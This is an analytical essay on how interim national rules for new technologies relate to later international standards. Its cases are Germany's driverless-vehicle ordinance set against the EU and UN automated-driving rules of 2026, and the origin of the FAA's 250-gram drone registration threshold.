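# Interim national rules for emerging technologies and their effect on later international standards

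## Interim rules, international standards and what it means for one to bind the other

Governments often regulate a new technology before countries have agreed on a common rule, and often call the early rule provisional. An international rule may follow years later, as a treaty, a United Nations regulation or a technical standard. By then the national rule may have shaped the international one. The national rule may also be replaced, or stay in force alongside the international one.

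Germany's rules for driverless vehicles show how hard it can be to tell which of these has happened. The *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022) set the conditions under which vehicles without a driver may use public roads in approved areas. European Union (EU) vehicle law at the time assumed a driver, so the German transport ministry offered its ordinance "für die Zwischenzeit" (for the meantime), until the EU harmonised the law by replacing differing national requirements with common ones.

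Common rules then began to appear. The EU opened an approval route in August 2022, but only for small production runs, as the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, explains in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026). In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The interim rule has nonetheless stayed in place. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) revised road-traffic law broadly, but the only part of the ordinance it changed was the section on test permits. Either the interim rule has outlived its purpose, or the harmonisation its makers expected has not really happened yet.

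### What makes a rule interim

An interim rule is one its makers present as provisional, through its title, an expiry or review date, or a stated intention to replace it. The legal forms of interim rules differ considerably in what happens if nobody acts.

A rule with an expiry date lapses if nobody acts, whereas a rule with only a review clause stays in force. Germany's ordinance on remote driving, in which a person steers the vehicle from elsewhere, took effect on 1 December 2025 and lapses after five years, according to the law firm CMS in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The driverless-vehicle ordinance has a review clause but no expiry date. The ministry planned to evaluate it after the end of 2023 and promised to adjust the text, where necessary, once the EU had adequate rules.

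An exemption excuses particular products or people from a law but leaves that law in force. Before the ordinance, German states used exemptions to let developers test self-driving vehicles on public roads, with a safety driver on board. EU law also allows an exemption for vehicle technologies that conflict with existing technical requirements, but the European Commission has to authorise the exemption.

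American agencies can also issue an interim final rule, which they put into force at once before inviting public comments. The rule is "final" because it has full legal effect and "interim" because the agency is ready to revise it. Elsewhere, officials issue guidelines instead of laws. Nobody can be prosecuted for ignoring a pure guideline, but a body that funds research can make compliance a condition of its grants, which makes the guideline almost as binding as a law for a laboratory that depends on them.

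A government's decision to label a rule provisional does not settle how long the rule will last. Germany's electric mobility act, which helps towns make electric cars more attractive to use, was due to expire on 31 December 2026. A government bill of August 2026, among the papers of the Deutscher Bundestag, would extend the act and make its framework lasting. Laws with no expiry date, meanwhile, sometimes end within a year or two. It is safer to use "interim" only for rules that were labelled that way, and then to examine how long they lasted. If the term covered only rules that had ended, whether interim rules can last would be settled by definition and could not be investigated.

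Governments can also call a rule interim without giving up much. The German ministry promised to adjust to EU law, and argued in the same document that further waiting would endanger the country's leading position in the technology. A government can sincerely intend to give way to a common rule and still hope the common rule will look like its own.

### How far an international rule obliges a state

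"International standard" here means any rule or specification agreed across countries. These differ widely in what they require of a government.

A treaty binds the states that join it. Germany belongs to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, so the ministry had to explain why driverless vehicles were compatible with it. It relied on recommendations that a UN road-safety forum published in 2018, which treat such vehicles as permissible if a person, inside the vehicle or far away, can switch the system off. The recommendations were not binding, but they gave governments a defensible way to interpret the binding convention.

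How far a UN vehicle regulation binds a country depends largely on the agreement under which it was adopted. Delegates adopted the 2026 rules on automated driving in identical form under two agreements with partly different members, as CTV News reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, manufacturers can sell a vehicle produced in one member country in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, through which the United States, Canada and China took part, does not provide this mutual recognition. Its members "may incorporate" the regulation into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Even under the 1958 agreement, a country that must admit vehicles approved elsewhere has not thereby promised to abolish its own approval route for other vehicles.

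Aviation has a third arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, adopts standards for flying, and a state that does not follow one must notify the organisation of the difference, so that neighbouring states and airlines at least know which rules apply there.

Trade law works more indirectly. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. A member that departs from such a standard may have to defend its reasons in a dispute.

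Many of the standards in question, including those published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), are voluntary. National legislators can change that by referring to a standard in law, and the legal duty then comes from the national law. The German ordinance requires the operators of driverless vehicles to manage their documents at least to the level of ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management. It gives a weaker role to ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of road vehicles. A manufacturer that follows the relevant part of ISO 26262 when describing its vehicle counts as having met the state of the art.

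A model law is not binding. The UN Commission on International Trade Law, for example, drafts model laws that a parliament can enact in full, change or ignore.

### Three senses of "bind"

People who say that an early rule will bind later ones may mean that it will impose a legal duty, create market pressure, or narrow what negotiators consider. Arguments about early regulation easily shift between these meanings.

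Legal duty runs mostly from international rules to national ones. An EU regulation can oblige Germany to change its ordinance, but no German ordinance can oblige the EU or a UN forum to adopt anything. If an interim national rule binds an international body, it must therefore do so in one of the other senses.

Market pressure can spread a national rule or lead firms to seek a common international one. When a large country sets a requirement, foreign firms may build every product to meet it, and their governments may then find it convenient to adopt the same requirement. A smaller market has less influence. Germany had its driverless-vehicle rules early, yet according to the studies and industry opinions that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages collected in 2026, the biggest obstacle to a broad market launch was the lack of internationally harmonised law and technical norms,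 because manufacturers could not sell enough vehicles outside Germany. Industry has its own reasons to want common rules, so this evidence is not neutral, but it suggests that firms were pressing for a common rule more than they were spreading the German one. An equivalence clause, which accepts compliance with another jurisdiction's comparable rule, can reduce some of this pressure. The German ordinance has one for approvals from other countries in the European Economic Area, provided the foreign authority tested to an equivalent standard.

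Narrowing is a subtler effect, in which an early rule limits the options that negotiators seriously consider. Negotiators usually start from a text that already works somewhere, brought by officials who know it well, and anyone who prefers a different approach has to draft it from scratch. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that soft early rules constrain later ones in this way because states add new layers on top of them. The 2026 UN rules appear to fit this description, since Connected Automated Driving traces the draft to a 2022 UN framework document and a set of guidelines on safety requirements and tests. But a text can also build on earlier ones because they were good. Showing that narrowing occurred would require finding an alternative that delegates could have chosen but never seriously discussed, which is difficult because proposals that nobody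 made leave few records.

### Four outcomes and the evidence each needs

Once there is an international rule, the national rule can have one of four outcomes, or different outcomes for different parts. One of these, copying, can also happen without an international rule.

- Carried over: the substance of the national rule reappears in a later international one because of the national rule. The "because" needs dates in the right order, a match on something specific, and a channel, such as a delegation that tabled the text or a drafting record that cites it.
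- Replaced: a later international or supranational rule displaces the national one with different content. A repeal is good evidence, though not conclusive if parliament re-enacts the same substance the next day. Without a repeal, the test is whether any case remains that the national rule still decides.
- Left in place: the national rule continues because the international rule does not cover it or does not oblige the state to change it. Survival alone proves little. One has to point to the gap in coverage or in duty, and rule out that the government is merely slow.
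- Copied abroad: other states or firms adopt the national rule without an international agreement. An acknowledgement by whoever did the copying is the best evidence, and contact between the officials involved is the next best.

The German ordinance so far appears to remain in place. The EU's small-series route is limited to 1,500 vehicles a year, which leaves room for a national route, and three months after the UN vote, Kizilirmak (2026), in *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, still described robotaxis as permissible in principle under German law. The ordinance's status could change. The secretary of the UN working group behind the new rules told AFP that he expected them to enter into force in January 2027, so it is too early to see much of their effect on the ordinance.

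Of the four claims, the claim that a rule was carried over is the most tempting to make and the easiest to get wrong, because the obvious evidence for it is similar wording. Two texts can have similar wording even if neither influenced the other.

An interim national rule and a later international standard may resemble each other because they share a source. The German ordinance takes most of its cybersecurity requirements from UN Regulation 155, an existing regulation on vehicle cybersecurity. If a later international text on driverless cars also draws on Regulation 155, the two will agree closely, but not because of anything Germany did.

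A draft international standard may also influence national rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, a delegate at the UN talks said her side had based a national regulation on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions. If such a regulation takes effect before the UN text does, anyone who looks only at the dates will wrongly conclude that the UN text was based on it.

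Two regulators may also write similar rules because they faced the same problem. The German ordinance lists thirteen kinds of data that a driverless vehicle must record, including speed and position. The UN rules also require vehicles to store safety-relevant data, which anybody who expects to investigate crashes would ask for.

An unusual category or arbitrary number that appears in both a national rule and a later international one is better evidence of influence than a sensible provision they share, because it is hard to explain by shared reasoning. Under the German ordinance, for example, manufacturers must assume that other moving vehicles can brake at no more than ten metres per second squared. Finding that figure in an international rule would be only mildly suggestive, because it is a round number and close to what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. A drafting record that named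 Germany as the source would be much stronger evidence, but it would still leave open the harder question of whether the negotiators would have reached a similar rule without the German text.

### Why early choices are hard to undo

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to become harder to depart from over time. Lock-in occurs when a rule or technology becomes so hard to change that it persists even when a better one is available.

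An electrician wiring a new house can put a socket almost anywhere, but the family does not yet know where the desk will stand. A year later they know, but by then the desk is next to the socket, the shelves fit around the desk, and the wall is plastered and painted. Each of these steps made moving the socket a little more expensive, which is path dependence. If the whole family agrees that the opposite wall would be better but the socket stays where it is because moving it costs too much, that is lock-in.

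David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the same predicament for whole technologies in 1980, and others now call it Collingridge's dilemma of control. Early on, a society can still steer a technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But, as Rabitz quotes him, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

Rules, like machines, can become hard to change in this way. The German ministry budgeted for eight new posts at two federal agencies to run its approval system, and it expected 85 per cent of operators to need a new ISO 9001 certificate, at a combined one-off cost to them of about €1.8 million. These sums are too small to make anyone keep a bad rule. The costs become serious when manufacturers design vehicles around a requirement, or when insurers and courts develop practices that assume it.

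An interim rule is one attempt to get around the dilemma. The government acts while the technology is still easy to steer and promises to correct the rule when it knows more. Whether it can keep that promise depends on how much others have built around the rule by the time of the review.

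## Automated driving: Germany's interim law and the United Nations rules of 2026

Germany passed two laws on automated driving before it issued the driverless-vehicle ordinance in 2022, and German officials were negotiating on the subject in Geneva throughout that period. Because the national and international rules developed at the same time, it is difficult to show that either caused the other, but in a few places the documents are specific enough to try.

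### A driver on standby

Germany's first act, in 2017, let a car drive itself for part of a journey while the driver looked away, provided the driver stayed ready to take over. It covered only functions that international vehicle rules described or for which the EU had granted an exemption. No international rule described such functions in 2017, so the act applied to very little.

In June 2020, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the Geneva body in which governments negotiate UN vehicle rules, adopted the missing rule, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. A car with such a system stays in its lane and keeps its distance without the driver's help. The forum capped the speed at 60 km/h, so on a motorway the system could be used only in a traffic jam.

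In September 2020, Germany's delegate proposed raising the speed cap from 60 to 130 km/h and, in a second document, allowing the system to change lanes. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020) list ten countries and the European Commission as broadly supportive. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals and pointed to the forum's existing work plan on automation. Switzerland opposed the higher speed, partly because it was already revising its traffic rules around the 60 km/h figure, even though Regulation 157 was three months old and not yet in force.

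A group with a British co-chair worked on the proposals through 2021. The American delegate wanted to separate emergency lane changes from those made for convenience, and to leave the latter to the forum's broader work on automated driving. In January 2022 the working party sent the forum a text that included both the higher speed and the lane changes, for a vote in June. The forum adopted it, and since January 2023 the regulation has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h.

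This is the clearest case of German influence on a UN vehicle rule, because it has a named delegation, a document and a result. But no German statute contained the substance of the negotiating proposal that Germany took to Geneva, so the episode does not support the idea that legislating early at home gave Germany its influence. The 130 km/h figure is not evidence of influence from German law in particular either, because it is the recommended speed on German motorways but the legal limit on those in Austria, France and Italy.

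### Taking the driver out

While that work went on, the German government decided not to wait for UN rules on vehicles with no driver. In February 2021 it sent a bill, marked as especially urgent, to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states. The bill became law in July.

The main new role in the Bundestag bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) is the *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor, a natural person who can switch off the driving function and authorise manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. If, for example, a lorry blocks the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid line, the vehicle must put itself into a "minimal-risk state", which usually means stopping somewhere safe, then propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The vehicle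 must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor orders it.

The bill also requires the system to put protecting human life first when the vehicle cannot avoid an accident. If lives are at risk whatever the vehicle does, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

The phrase about "the meantime" comes from this bill. The ministry repeated it almost word for word in the 2022 ordinance, along with the warning about Germany's lead. The passage on alternatives contains only an assertion of that warning, with no estimate of what Germany would have lost from a year's delay.

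### How the ordinance works

EU law normally determines which vehicles manufacturers may sell, so the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr had to explain why Germany could make its own rule. In its memorandum to the ordinance, the ministry argued that EU vehicle law is written for vehicles with a driver, as its requirements for everything from the seat to the field of view show. A driverless shuttle might therefore not be a motor vehicle in the EU's sense, and be closer to a robot. Germany could regulate whatever EU law did not cover, though its approvals would be valid only on German territory. This argument becomes weaker each time the EU or the UN extends its rules to driverless vehicles.

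An operator needs three permissions, in order. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, first approves the vehicle. The authority responsible for the roads, usually a state authority, then approves a particular operating area in agreement with the local government concerned. The operator can register the vehicle for use there only after both approvals.

UN experts were still drafting many of the technical rules the KBA would have liked to test against. Where a requirement could not yet be tested, the ministry was willing to accept the manufacturer's own declaration of compliance for a transitional period. This introduced an element of self-certification into type approval, a system in which an authority must approve a design before sale.

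Where test criteria did exist, the ministry borrowed them. It took criteria for emergency braking from UN Regulation 152 and for lane changes from UN Regulation 79. Its rule for a car that cuts in ahead of the driverless vehicle is a good example of how closely the two levels of law are entangled. The vehicle must avoid a collision whenever

TTC ≥ *v*/2*a* + *τ*/2 + *t*

where TTC is the time to collision at the moment the other car has crossed the lane edge by 30 centimetres, *v* is the closing speed, *a* is the braking deceleration, *τ* is the time the brakes need to reach full force and *t* is the reaction time.

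The first term accounts for the braking itself. A vehicle that brakes at *a* needs *v*/*a* seconds to lose the speed difference. It closes the gap at an average of *v*/2 during that time, so it covers a distance that would have taken *v*/2*a* seconds at the original closing speed. The second term allows for brakes that deliver, on average, half their force while they build up. With the ordinance's values for an ordinary vehicle (6 metres per second squared, 0.3 seconds and 0.1 seconds) and a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. For a shuttle with standing passengers, which must brake more gently, it is 3.63 seconds. Below the threshold, the vehicle need only brake to soften the impact.

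The rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Regulation 157 has the same 0.72 seconds, 30 centimetres and 6 metres per second squared, but adds 0.35 seconds to the first term where the German figures add 0.25. Two groups of engineers are unlikely to have arrived at 0.72 independently, so here the unusual figure is a sign of influence, which ran from the UN to Germany. The ministry took a formula from 2020 and made it slightly stricter.

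The ministry estimated that the law would cost businesses about €11.3 million a year, plus a one-time €2.1 million. Manufacturers would bear about €0.8 million of the annual cost and operators nearly all the rest. The ministry assumed 80 new operating areas a year with four vehicles each, which implies an annual cost to operators of roughly €33,000 per vehicle, before fees. The figure of 80 is a guess, based on the assumption that each of Germany's roughly 400 districts would have one operating area within five years.

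Public authorities would spend about €7 million a year. The 2021 bill put the share of the states and municipalities at around €400,000, but the 2022 memorandum puts it at €6.3 million. The memorandum's figure is €395,300 multiplied by sixteen states, so the earlier figure probably covered a single state. These estimates are rough, but the correction shows that an interim rule can cost much more to administer than its makers first tell parliament.

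The equivalence clause covers an approval from elsewhere in the European Economic Area only if the foreign authority tested to an equivalent standard and specified, in general terms, the kind of area in which the vehicle can drive itself. The ministry included the clause to avoid a barrier to the free movement of goods. An operator with such an approval still needs local permission for the streets where the vehicle will drive. The clause also does not help German manufacturers sell in France, for which they needed a European or UN rule.

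### The European route

The EU's small-series route is based on Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The cap of 1,500 registrations a year applies to each vehicle type across the whole Union, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). That is enough for a pilot fleet in several cities but far too few for a mass-market car.

The 2026 amendment lifts the cap only for automated valet parking, in which a car finds its own space in a car park at no more than 30 km/h. In exchange, the Commission added tests. One places the manufacturer's "smallest relevant object" (the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect) behind a curve on a ramp, and the car has to stop before reaching it. The Commission justified the change partly by citing new UN requirements for steering and braking, and it adjusted several EU definitions to match the UN's work. It also described valet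 parking as the place to start, which suggests it intends to lift the cap for other uses later.

None of this has displaced the German ordinance, and the ministry's promise helps to explain why. The ordinance is to give way to common rules once the EU has sufficient rules on both the approval and the operation of such vehicles. The EU has been developing rules on approval, but Regulation 2022/1426 leaves member states free to regulate how and where driverless vehicles circulate. The EU may therefore never meet the second condition, and the promise may have little effect.

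### One text under two treaties

On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 Agreement and a twin global technical regulation under the 1998 Agreement. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and two categories of light vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

A manufacturer must show, mainly through a safety case, that its system drives at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system (company procedures for finding and controlling risks) and monitor its vehicles after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that Japan's delegate, presenting the drafts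 in March 2026, said they rely on these elements more than on strict test methods and pass marks. This approach is appealing because no test track can reproduce every street, but two competent authorities could read the same safety case and disagree. Delegates were still working on a guidance and interpretation document when they sent the rules to the vote.

More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement, the treaty with mutual recognition, took part in the vote and agreed unanimously, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that Switzerland's delegate had asked in January whether one paragraph on the powers of approval authorities would also apply to those that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. The British delegate answered that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval.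 The exchange shows that mutual recognition requires a government to trust a foreign office's judgement, which is based on a long and partly confidential argument.

The 1998 Agreement requires less of its members. A member country is expected to begin its domestic process for adopting all or part of a global technical regulation. If it concludes that it cannot adopt the regulation, it notifies the forum in writing and gives the reason. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets out this procedure. NHTSA leads the American delegation. Thirteen countries voted for the automated driving regulation under this agreement.

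Reports conflict on when the rules take effect. UN News gave roughly one month from the vote, while the secretary of the working party told AFP that he expected January 2027. January is better supported for Regulation 185. In a depositary notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called the text a draft. Under the 1958 Agreement, parties have six months from notification to object, in this case until 30 January 2027, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do so. Even if it takes effect, it will not apply in a country that has notified its disagreement or its intention not to apply it. The vote itself establishes the global technical regulation, with no objection period, but that regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into domestic law.

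Automated driving must also be lawful under road traffic rules, which are separate from vehicle approval. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required every moving vehicle to have a driver, and its members have amended it twice to accommodate automation. The first amendment, in force since March 2016, accepted systems that comply with UN vehicle rules or that the driver can override or switch off. The second, Article 34 *bis*, took effect in July 2022, after the German ministry had written its memorandum. It treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated system that complies with domestic technical rules, any applicable international instrument and domestic law on operation. The article applies only within the country whose domestic rules the system meets.

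So a country that relies on the convention to allow driverless cars also needs national legislation. A manufacturer may soon be able to sell a German-approved robotaxi in dozens of other countries, but each country will still decide whether the vehicle may carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

### What became of the German features

The comparison below covers the ordinance, the EU regulation and Regulation 185 on four points. The German entries come from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, the EU entries from the European Commission, and the UN entries from the session reports and the outline that NHTSA published.

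| | German ordinance (2022) | EU regulation, as amended in 2026 | UN Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety documentation | Safety concept with a hazard analysis, which the KBA checks, plus numerical pass criteria | Technical specifications and test scenarios; for valet parking the approval authority sets the pass marks | Safety case, with less reliance on pass marks |
| Safety management | No separate general duty on the manufacturer | Manufacturer must have a system that also covers its suppliers | Audited system for the whole life cycle |
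| Operating area | General description from the manufacturer, then official approval of a mapped area | Conditions of use that the manufacturer specifies | Conditions of use that the manufacturer specifies |
| Human supervision | A qualified person able to switch off the driving function at any time | For valet parking, a manual that assigns responsible persons and tasks | None in NHTSA's outline |

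Safety management is the easiest of the four to judge. It is central to the UN text, but the ordinance has an equivalent only for cybersecurity, where the ministry had borrowed from the UN. The negotiators therefore cannot have taken the idea from the ordinance.

The local operating area and the technical supervisor are the most distinctive features of the German law, and there is no sign that the UN rules adopted either. The German supervisor must be an engineer or certified technician with the manufacturer's training and a licence for that class of vehicle. After the vehicle has stopped in its minimal-risk state, the supervisor must investigate why before letting it continue. NHTSA's outline may be incomplete, but it would be odd for it to omit so large a requirement. Both features remain in German law because they govern how people use a vehicle on particular roads, while Regulation 185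 governs the approval of the vehicle.

Germany's rules cannot be shown to have influenced the UN's requirements for safety documentation. The German safety concept and the UN safety case both require the manufacturer to identify hazards and justify its response to each. But the ministry based its version on the ISO standards for functional safety and for the safety of intended functions. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American industry association, the UN's core definitions also follow established international standards. This shared origin could explain the similarity.

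No single country led the drafting either. The drafting group had six co-chairs, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Third progress report on the development of a GTR and UN Regulation* (2025). Richard Damm, a German official who has also headed the KBA, chaired the working party above that group. Germany could have influenced the text through him, but his position doesn't show what he used it for. If Germany did shape the text, its regulatory capacity (the staff and expertise it could send to Geneva) may have mattered more than the ordinance.

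The required level of safety also differs. German test cases must be able to prove that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones, whereas the UN benchmark is a competent and careful driver. It is not obvious which is stricter, because human drivers include drunk and exhausted people, so a system could be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one.

Germany's ordinance has required driverless vehicles to detect animals since 2022. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures asked the UN working party to include animals in its definition of other road users. Some experts wondered whether that would oblige a car to respond to insects, and the working party postponed the question until July. The draft UN rules already listed animal behaviours in an annex, but the session report mentions no German precedent.

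The best evidence that a German provision was carried over comes from EU law. An annex to the ordinance has a drawing, Figure 1, of the gaps a vehicle must leave when it turns into or crosses a road. The caption begins "Visualisierung der Abstände beim Einbiegen und Kreuzen". The EU regulation also has a Figure 1, which the Commission replaced in 2026, and its caption, "Visualisation of the distances during turning and crossings", is a literal translation of those words. The dates fit too, since the ministry sent its text to the Bundesrat in February 2022 and the EU regulation followed in August. Germany also notified the ordinance to the Commission under the directive on draft technical rules, so there was a formal channel for sharing the text.

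German and EU experts were working on the same problem in the same months and may both have used an earlier draft, so the match between their texts does not quite prove that the EU rule drew on the German one. It is still much closer than any match between the ordinance and Regulation 185. If the German text was the source, the interim ordinance did shape the harmonised European rule it was meant to precede, in a diagram about junctions.

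### American self-certification

The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can act afterwards if they do not. The Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires these standards to be objective, which manufacturers need in order to know whether their vehicles comply.

NHTSA published the draft global text for comment in January 2026 and asked where it might conflict with American standards. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, raised many objections. It said that nobody has yet measured how well a "competent and careful human driver" drives, so no manufacturer can certify that its system drives as well. It called the rule that a system's driving "shall not cause collisions" unachievable as written. A duty to obey traffic rules is also a problem,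 because states and towns write those rules and many require judgement.

The objection to safety management is more fundamental. American standards regulate how a vehicle performs, while the UN text also regulates how a company works, including, in some places, the qualifications of the people who build its simulations. The Alliance argued that such rules set no minimum for performance and depend on the reviewer's judgement. It suggested that NHTSA keep some of these rules by putting the measurable requirements into federal standards and the documentation and reporting duties into ordinary regulations, which the agency can already issue.

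The Alliance has an interest in light regulation, and some of its complaints are about cost. For instance, it noted that a threshold based on "medical attention" might require a company to report someone who bought a bandage at a pharmacy. But the requirement that standards be objective is a legal constraint that NHTSA would face even if no manufacturer objected.

Despite all this, the Alliance supported adopting the global text, and the United States voted for it in June. This makes sense under the 1998 Agreement, because a yes vote commits the United States to a domestic process whose outcome is open and gives American firms a text similar to the one their foreign customers will apply. It does not give those firms recognition abroad, so a manufacturer that certifies its own robotaxi in Arizona will still need approval from an authority in a country in the 1958 Agreement before it can sell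 the vehicle there under Regulation 185. The Alliance hopes for some eventual reciprocity between the two groups of countries, perhaps based on voluntary standards or NHTSA's consumer crash-rating programme.

Self-certification therefore does not change for now. If NHTSA proposes to adopt parts of the text, it will have to go through public notice and comment again and settle how a federal rule would affect the state laws that now govern much of the testing and use of driverless cars.

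### China's national rule

China, which had already started on domestic rules, also voted for the text under the 1998 Agreement. Its delegate described a national regulation based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions added. She told the working party in January 2026 that the regulation conformed to China's regulatory system, according to GlobalAutoRegs. She welcomed the UN documents and said more work remained.

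The national additions could matter more than the shared base. The UN negotiators deliberately left much of the detail to the manufacturer's safety case. If a country prescribes its own tests for those details, a company can satisfy the global text and still fail the national rule, and the 1998 Agreement gives the company no right to have a foreign approval accepted instead. Carmakers would then describe safety in the same terms in Europe and China but still have to prove it separately in each.

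## Small drones: temporary permissions, a weight limit and the replacement of national rules

Carmakers and governments had a forum in Geneva that was drafting a common text. Aviation regulators had nothing comparable when small drones went on sale, so each had to decide how to handle flying cameras that the law often treated as aircraft. The first American measures were stopgaps, but one of them included a 250-gram weight limit that has since spread to drone laws in much of the world.

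### American stopgaps

Congress first told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to integrate drones into the national airspace in 2012, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. Because a general rule would take years, Section 333 of the 2012 act let the transport secretary clear particular drones for flight in the meantime. A company that wanted to photograph roofs for money, for example, had to petition for its own exemption from rules written for crewed aircraft. The FAA granted about 3,000 exemptions, according to the European Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Explanatory Note on 'Prototype' Commission Regulation on Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2016).

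Hobbyists needed no exemption because Section 336 of the same act barred the FAA from making rules about model aircraft flown for recreation under certain safety conditions. But in 2015 the FAA expected Americans to buy 1.6 million drones for recreation, about half of them in the last three months of the year. Reports of potentially unsafe flights had more than doubled since February.

The FAA responded on 16 December with an interim final rule, *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015). It took effect five days later, and the public could comment until mid-January. The owner of a drone weighing more than 250 grams but less than 55 pounds (about 25 kg) had to register online, pay $5 and mark the aircraft with a number. The FAA expected registration and marking to cost $56 million through 2020 and claimed a net saving of $327 million compared with registering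 commercial drones on the paper forms that aeroplane owners use. The saving mostly reflects the high cost of the paper system.

A hobbyist named Taylor challenged the rule on 24 December, arguing in *Taylor v FAA* (2015) that his aircraft met the definition in section 336 and that the FAA therefore had no power to regulate them. In May 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed. Its ruling in the case, by then renamed *Taylor v. Huerta*, struck down the rule for model aircraft but left it in force for other drones. Congress restored the requirement that December in the annual defence act, so a rule that the FAA had made in a hurry and invited the public to help revise had more legal support after two years than at the start.

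The section 333 exemptions did not last as long. In 2016 the FAA replaced these case-by-case permissions with a general rule, Part 107, for drones of up to 55 pounds. According to AIN (2026), Part 107 allowed flights in daylight and within the pilot's sight, with limited flights beyond that under waivers and exemptions.

### How a task force arrived at 250 grams

The weight limit in the registration rule came from a task force of 25 members, including pilots' associations, drone makers, Amazon and Walmart. They met for three days in November 2015, and their calculation is in the FAA's *RTF ARC Recommendations Final Report* (2015).

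The members considered only the risk to people on the ground, because they had no data on collisions between drones and aircraft. They started from an impact energy of 80 joules. According to a 2012 report by MITRE, an American research organisation, an object that strikes a person's head with that much energy has a 30 per cent chance of killing them. MITRE's source was a study for the British defence ministry.

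A falling drone speeds up until the drag of the air balances its weight:

*mg* = ½*ρSCV*²

where *m* is the drone's mass, *g* is gravitational acceleration, *ρ* is the density of air, *S* is the area the drone presents to the air, *C* is its drag coefficient and *V* is its speed. The drone's kinetic energy *E* is ½*mV*². Substituting for *V*² gives

*E* = *m*²*g* / (*ρSC*)

The task force assumed an area of 0.02 square metres (10 by 20 centimetres) and a drag coefficient of 0.3. Those values and 80 joules give a mass of 245 grams and a speed of 25.6 metres per second, which the task force reported as 250 grams and 25 metres per second.

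The calculated weight limit is quite sensitive to the drag coefficient. A value of 0.3 suits a smooth, rounded object, but a box has a coefficient of about 1, which would put the limit near 450 grams. A tumbling quadcopter may not be any more like a smooth, rounded object than a box.

The members then estimated how often such a drone would kill someone. They multiplied its area by a population density of 0.0039 people per square metre (10,000 per square mile), by the 20 per cent of people they assumed to be outdoors and exposed, and by the 30 per cent chance of death. They divided the result by 100, the number of hours they expected a drone to fly between failures:

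0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 / 100 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁸

This is less than one death in 20 million flight hours. The task force put the acceptable risk for commercial air transport at about 10⁻⁹ per hour and the actual risk in general aviation, which includes most private flying, at about 5 × 10⁻⁵. It thought a figure between these two was reasonable.

Several of these choices make the drone look safer than it is. The area of the human body cancels out of the task force's formula, so the calculation treats a pedestrian as a point with no width, which a falling drone will rarely hit. *A Model of Human Harm from a Falling Unmanned Aircraft* (2016) adds that the assumed population density and exposure amount to four people on an American football field. It also criticises the task force's safety goal, which rests on a ground fatality rate about 100 times the actual rate.

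Some members still thought the limit was too strict, because making people register toys would discredit the whole scheme. Other countries had set or were considering higher cutoffs, of 1 or 2 kg. Some members cited 25 years of bird-strike records, in which birds of around four pounds very rarely caused a fatal accident. Others wanted no exemption for drones of any size. The task force had three days to settle the matter. It compromised on 250 grams and presented the limit as part of a package with the free, simple registration that members also wanted. *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category* (2017) stresses that the task force itself said it had not determined the weight rigorously.

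The members had agreed to the number "for registration purposes only", and they asked the FAA not to base operational restrictions or categories on it later unless safety required them. In 2021 the FAA amended Part 107 to allow some flights over people, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes. The lightest category in that amendment covers drones of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less.

### Whether Europe took the number from America

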